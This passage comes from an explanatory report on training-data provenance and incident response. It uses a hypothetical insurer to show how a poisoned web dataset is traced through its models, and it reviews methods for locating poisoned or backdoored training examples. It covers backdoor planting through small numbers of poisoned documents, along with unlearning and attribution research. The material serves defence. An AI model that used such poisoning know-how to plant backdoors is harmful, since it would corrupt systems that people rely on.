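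A comes last, even though it contains the contractor's false labels, because the table covers tampering by outsiders and the contractor was an insider. Some of the points are also guesses. Nobody has checked C for medical data, so its 2 for sensitivity could easily be a 3. A ranking like this can help a small team decide what to examine first, but a low total doesn't justify skipping the examination.

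The insurer can use Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, which covers 15 risks, to connect each dataset to threats and controls. The map shows where each risk enters a system, where someone might notice it and where to act. For example, staff might notice data poisoning while filtering data or testing the model, or only later, when the model misbehaves. The map does not estimate how likely any risk is, so the insurer still has to judge that.

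The links between risks and controls are also uneven. Google lists five controls for data poisoning, including an inventory of models and data, but only one for unauthorised training data, which is cleaning the data. Curry and Beanish add a second, making sure that data is authorised for its purpose. Neither source links the inventory to unauthorised data. Anyone who uses the map should add that link, because the insurer can't keep B out of training unless it knows where B is.

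For the risk of excessive data handling, Google's map recommends automatic alerts for models trained on outdated data. When the insurer deleted the letters of the 2,000 customers who objected in June, such a system could have alerted the owner of version 1 that the model had been trained on those letters.

Google gave data from the framework to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group it co-founded, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The coalition plans to keep its own version of the map up to date.

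### Finding every affected model

Suppose that on 14 September, after the insurer has trained both versions of its sorting model, the publisher of C sends a warning. Someone has bought a lapsed domain on the list and replaced its pages. The insurer finds 300 pages from that domain among the 1,048,576 items it cleared for training in February. Its staff could proceed as follows:

1. Stop new training on C, and preserve the files and logs before anyone overwrites them.
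2. Follow the lineage graph forward from C to the base model, both sorting models and the fraud team's test model.
3. Search all storage for files with the same hashes as the February pages, in case someone copied them without leaving a link in the graph. *TAIBOM* suggests comparing hashes to detect reused datasets.
4. Find out when the pages changed, and clear any model that learned only from earlier copies.

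The models are affected only if the attacker replaced the pages before the insurer downloaded them in February. If the publisher hashed the pages when it compiled the list, the insurer can compare those hashes with its February copy. If they match, the attacker replaced the pages after the download, and all four models are unaffected. If they don't match, the insurer should look at what changed, because the original owner may have updated the pages before selling the domain. If the insurer has deleted its February copy, it can't rule out the attack and has to treat all four models as affected.

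If data was altered inside the insurer's own storage, the insurer makes a similar comparison. The change happened between the last check that matched and the first that didn't. If the insurer checks its files once a year, that period could include every training run. If the training program hashes the data it loads, the insurer can tell whether each run used the altered data.

Logs can narrow the period further if they still exist. Curry and Beanish recommend Google's Cloud Asset Inventory, which keeps up to 35 days of history on when someone created, changed or deleted a resource. On 14 September, its history would reach back only to 10 August. To investigate a change made in February, the insurer would need other logs or an earlier export.

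This trace began with a warning from the publisher. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cautions that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" to improve supply chain security. Organisations also need to connect it to vulnerability scanning and management tools, and to security advisories. A scanner could alert the insurer to a problem with dataset C only if someone published an advisory that identified the dataset the same way as the insurer's record. *TAIBOM* extends the idea to training software, so that a company could find every model it trained with a flawed library.

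### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Such a warning came late for LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION, the non-profit that published the list, took it offline. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and other partners.

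Developers who had kept the original list could compare it with the new one and delete anything the new one left out. It was harder to establish what they had already used. Links stop working over time, so two developers who downloaded images from the same list a year apart would have had different collections. A developer whose records listed only "LAION-5B" would have known that the warning applied, but not whether its files contained the illegal images. Its staff could not safely look through the files either, because possessing such images is a crime in many countries.

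People who used someone else's model could find out that it was trained on LAION-5B only if its developer had said so, and they had no files to compare with the cleaned list. The insurer would be in the same position after the warning about C if it had bought its base model.

### Rollback, retraining or withdrawal

If the comparison shows that the attacker's pages were already in the February download, the insurer can't solve the problem by going back from version 2 to version 1, because both descend from the same base model. It might have saved copies of the base model during pre-training, and a copy from before the program read any of the 300 pages would be clean. But if the program read the items in random order, it would have reached the first of those pages after about 3,500 items on average, or 0.3% of the way through. Restarting from a copy that early would mean repeating almost all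 of the pre-training.

Ignoring the 300 pages would be risky, even though they are only about 0.03% of the collection, because Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents regardless of the amount of clean data. Unlearning is not dependable either, since none of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested worked against every attack.

That leaves retraining, which means removing the 300 pages, training a new base model and fine-tuning it on the 338,000 remaining letters. Before starting, the insurer should check who owns the other domains in C, because someone who bought one may have bought several. Otherwise, it could pay for a second training run and get the same backdoor.

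The insurer also has to decide what to do with the existing models in the meantime. The fraud model is only a test, so the insurer can withdraw it with little disruption. If it withdrew the sorting model, staff would have to sort every letter by hand. A misdirected letter usually causes only a short delay, so the insurer could reasonably keep version 2 running for a few weeks while people check the letters that would do the most harm if sent to the wrong desk. Checking a random sample would be less useful, because a backdoor may affect only the letters that contain its trigger.

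This compromise would be wrong if the insurer had trained on data without permission.

The insurer should tell the claims handlers first, because they are most likely to notice strange results. It should also tell the fraud team and any company that received a copy of the model. Once version 3 is ready, the insurer can run old letters through it and have people review those that it sorts differently from version 2. Customers whose claims suffered should then get a correction and an explanation.

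Privacy law may also set a deadline for reporting the incident. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes a security failure that leads to the unlawful alteration of personal data. An organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This rule would probably apply if an intruder had rewritten customers' letters in the insurer's storage. It is less likely to apply if a stranger changed a public website that the insurer later copied.

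### Tracing a fault to individual examples

When a publisher identifies the bad domain, the insurer knows which pages to remove. When the only evidence is a wrong answer from a model, someone has to work backwards from the answer to the training data. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, presented an early method for doing this. It starts with one misclassified input and needs the model and all its training data:

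1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Fine-tune the model to forget one group while keeping what it learned from the rest.
3. Measure the model's error on the misclassified input, counting the attacker's chosen answer as correct. If the error doesn't rise, the group is innocent, so discard it.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until only the responsible ones are left.

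In one test, the error started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after an innocent group's influence was removed from the model and rose to 6.91 after a poisoned group's influence was removed. In nine tests on image and malware classifiers, with up to 2.6 million training examples, the method found 96.8–99.9% of the poisoned examples, and 98.4–99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on one graphics processor.

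High precision matters because the result may lead to an accusation. If the method performed at the bottom of these ranges on 200 mislabelled letters, it would find about 194 and wrongly flag about three. The insurer's case could be harder, though. Shan and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training data in three of the attacks they tested, whereas 200 letters are less than 0.1% of the insurer's training data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that the method performs less well on unbalanced data, and an insurer probably receives far more letters about some kinds of claim than others.

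Another approach, training-data attribution, estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Many of its methods use an influence function:

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ t

Here t is the gradient of the model's error on a training example, g is the gradient on the output under investigation, and H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. The result estimates how the output would change if the training example counted for slightly more. H is too large to compute exactly for a modern model, so researchers approximate it. When Shan and colleagues tried an influence function on a small image classifier, its precision and recall were below 69%. With a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

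Later methods are much faster. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) computes a gradient for every training example once, stores it in compressed form and reuses it for each new question. The table shows the computing resources its most accurate setting needed for each model. The tests ran on one Nvidia H200 processor, or two for the largest model.

| Model | Training examples | Preparation | Storage | Time per batch of questions |
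|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 233,000 | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 287 seconds for 487 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2.2 million | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 seconds for 1,000 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 3.8 million | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds for 1,000 |

The method is weaker on accuracy. For GPT-2, Li and colleagues retrained the model on 100 random halves of its data and compared the results with their predictions. The average correlation was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. A slower method reached 0.39 but took 20 hours to answer the same questions. They could not feasibly retrain the larger models that many times, so they used indirect tests. In one, a language model rated the relevance of the top example found for each question, giving an average of about 3 out of 5. The tests on the two larger models covered only fine-tuning data, so they would be more relevant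 to the letters in A than to the pages in C.

Other researchers face the same difficulty in checking their results. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) limits its retraining experiments to models of up to 160 million parameters, mainly because of the cost. Better software will help somewhat. The library presented in *dattri-LLM* (2026) runs 3.2 times faster on average than the fastest existing libraries.

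A method that predicts ordinary influence well may still miss poisoned examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test on three language models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a backdoor. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so alike. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations of text, identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. But finding 250 examples among 5,000 is far easier than finding 200 letters among 340,000.

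Attribution can also help remove bad data before retraining. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed the 30 training examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model. In one of the settings tested, attribution improved the model's safety more than a classifier that only read the examples. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies a related idea to models that write code. A language model reads a description of the unsafe behaviour and judges whether candidate training examples do the same thing.

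### Searching for matching text

The quickest tools search a model's training data for the words it produced, without using the model's parameters. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The largest has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It then selects the longer and rarer matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer took 4.46 seconds on a machine with no graphics processor, but the index needed 40 terabytes of fast disk storage.

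Liu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same phrase elsewhere or put it together itself. The tool can also miss a true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first less often than a rival method, by 30 to 45 percentage points, although it did better on very short ones.

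The insurer's sorting model produces only a category, so there is no text to trace. Its assistant for claims handlers writes text, but the insurer could trace that text to the training data only if the model's developer held the data and offered such a search. An index of the insurer's own files would still be useful. If the publisher of C reported a sentence that the attacker had planted, the insurer could use the index to find every dataset that contained it, including renamed copies.

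### Whether records make incidents fewer or shorter

Official support for these records is much stronger than the published measurements behind it. NCSC NZ's *Joint Guidance* (2026) states that adoption of software bills of materials "continues to spread globally across industries and sectors", but this refers to ordinary software, and it gives no figures. The G7 agencies explain how a bill of materials for AI should help, but don't report how many organisations keep one, what it costs them or whether they have fewer incidents. Erfan and colleagues measured how complete the information on public model pages was, but even a complete record may go unused in an emergency.

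Comparing organisations would be difficult in any case, because those that keep good records probably also have larger security teams and may report more incidents because they detect more. Response times are easier to compare fairly. The insurer could secretly train a small test model on a copy of dataset C, then ask two employees to find every model that used C, one with the lineage graph and the other by asking colleagues and searching folders. After several such drills with different people, the insurer would know how much time the graph saves and how often it misses the test model. It should also count the hours its staff spend maintaining the records, to judge whether the faster search justifies that time.
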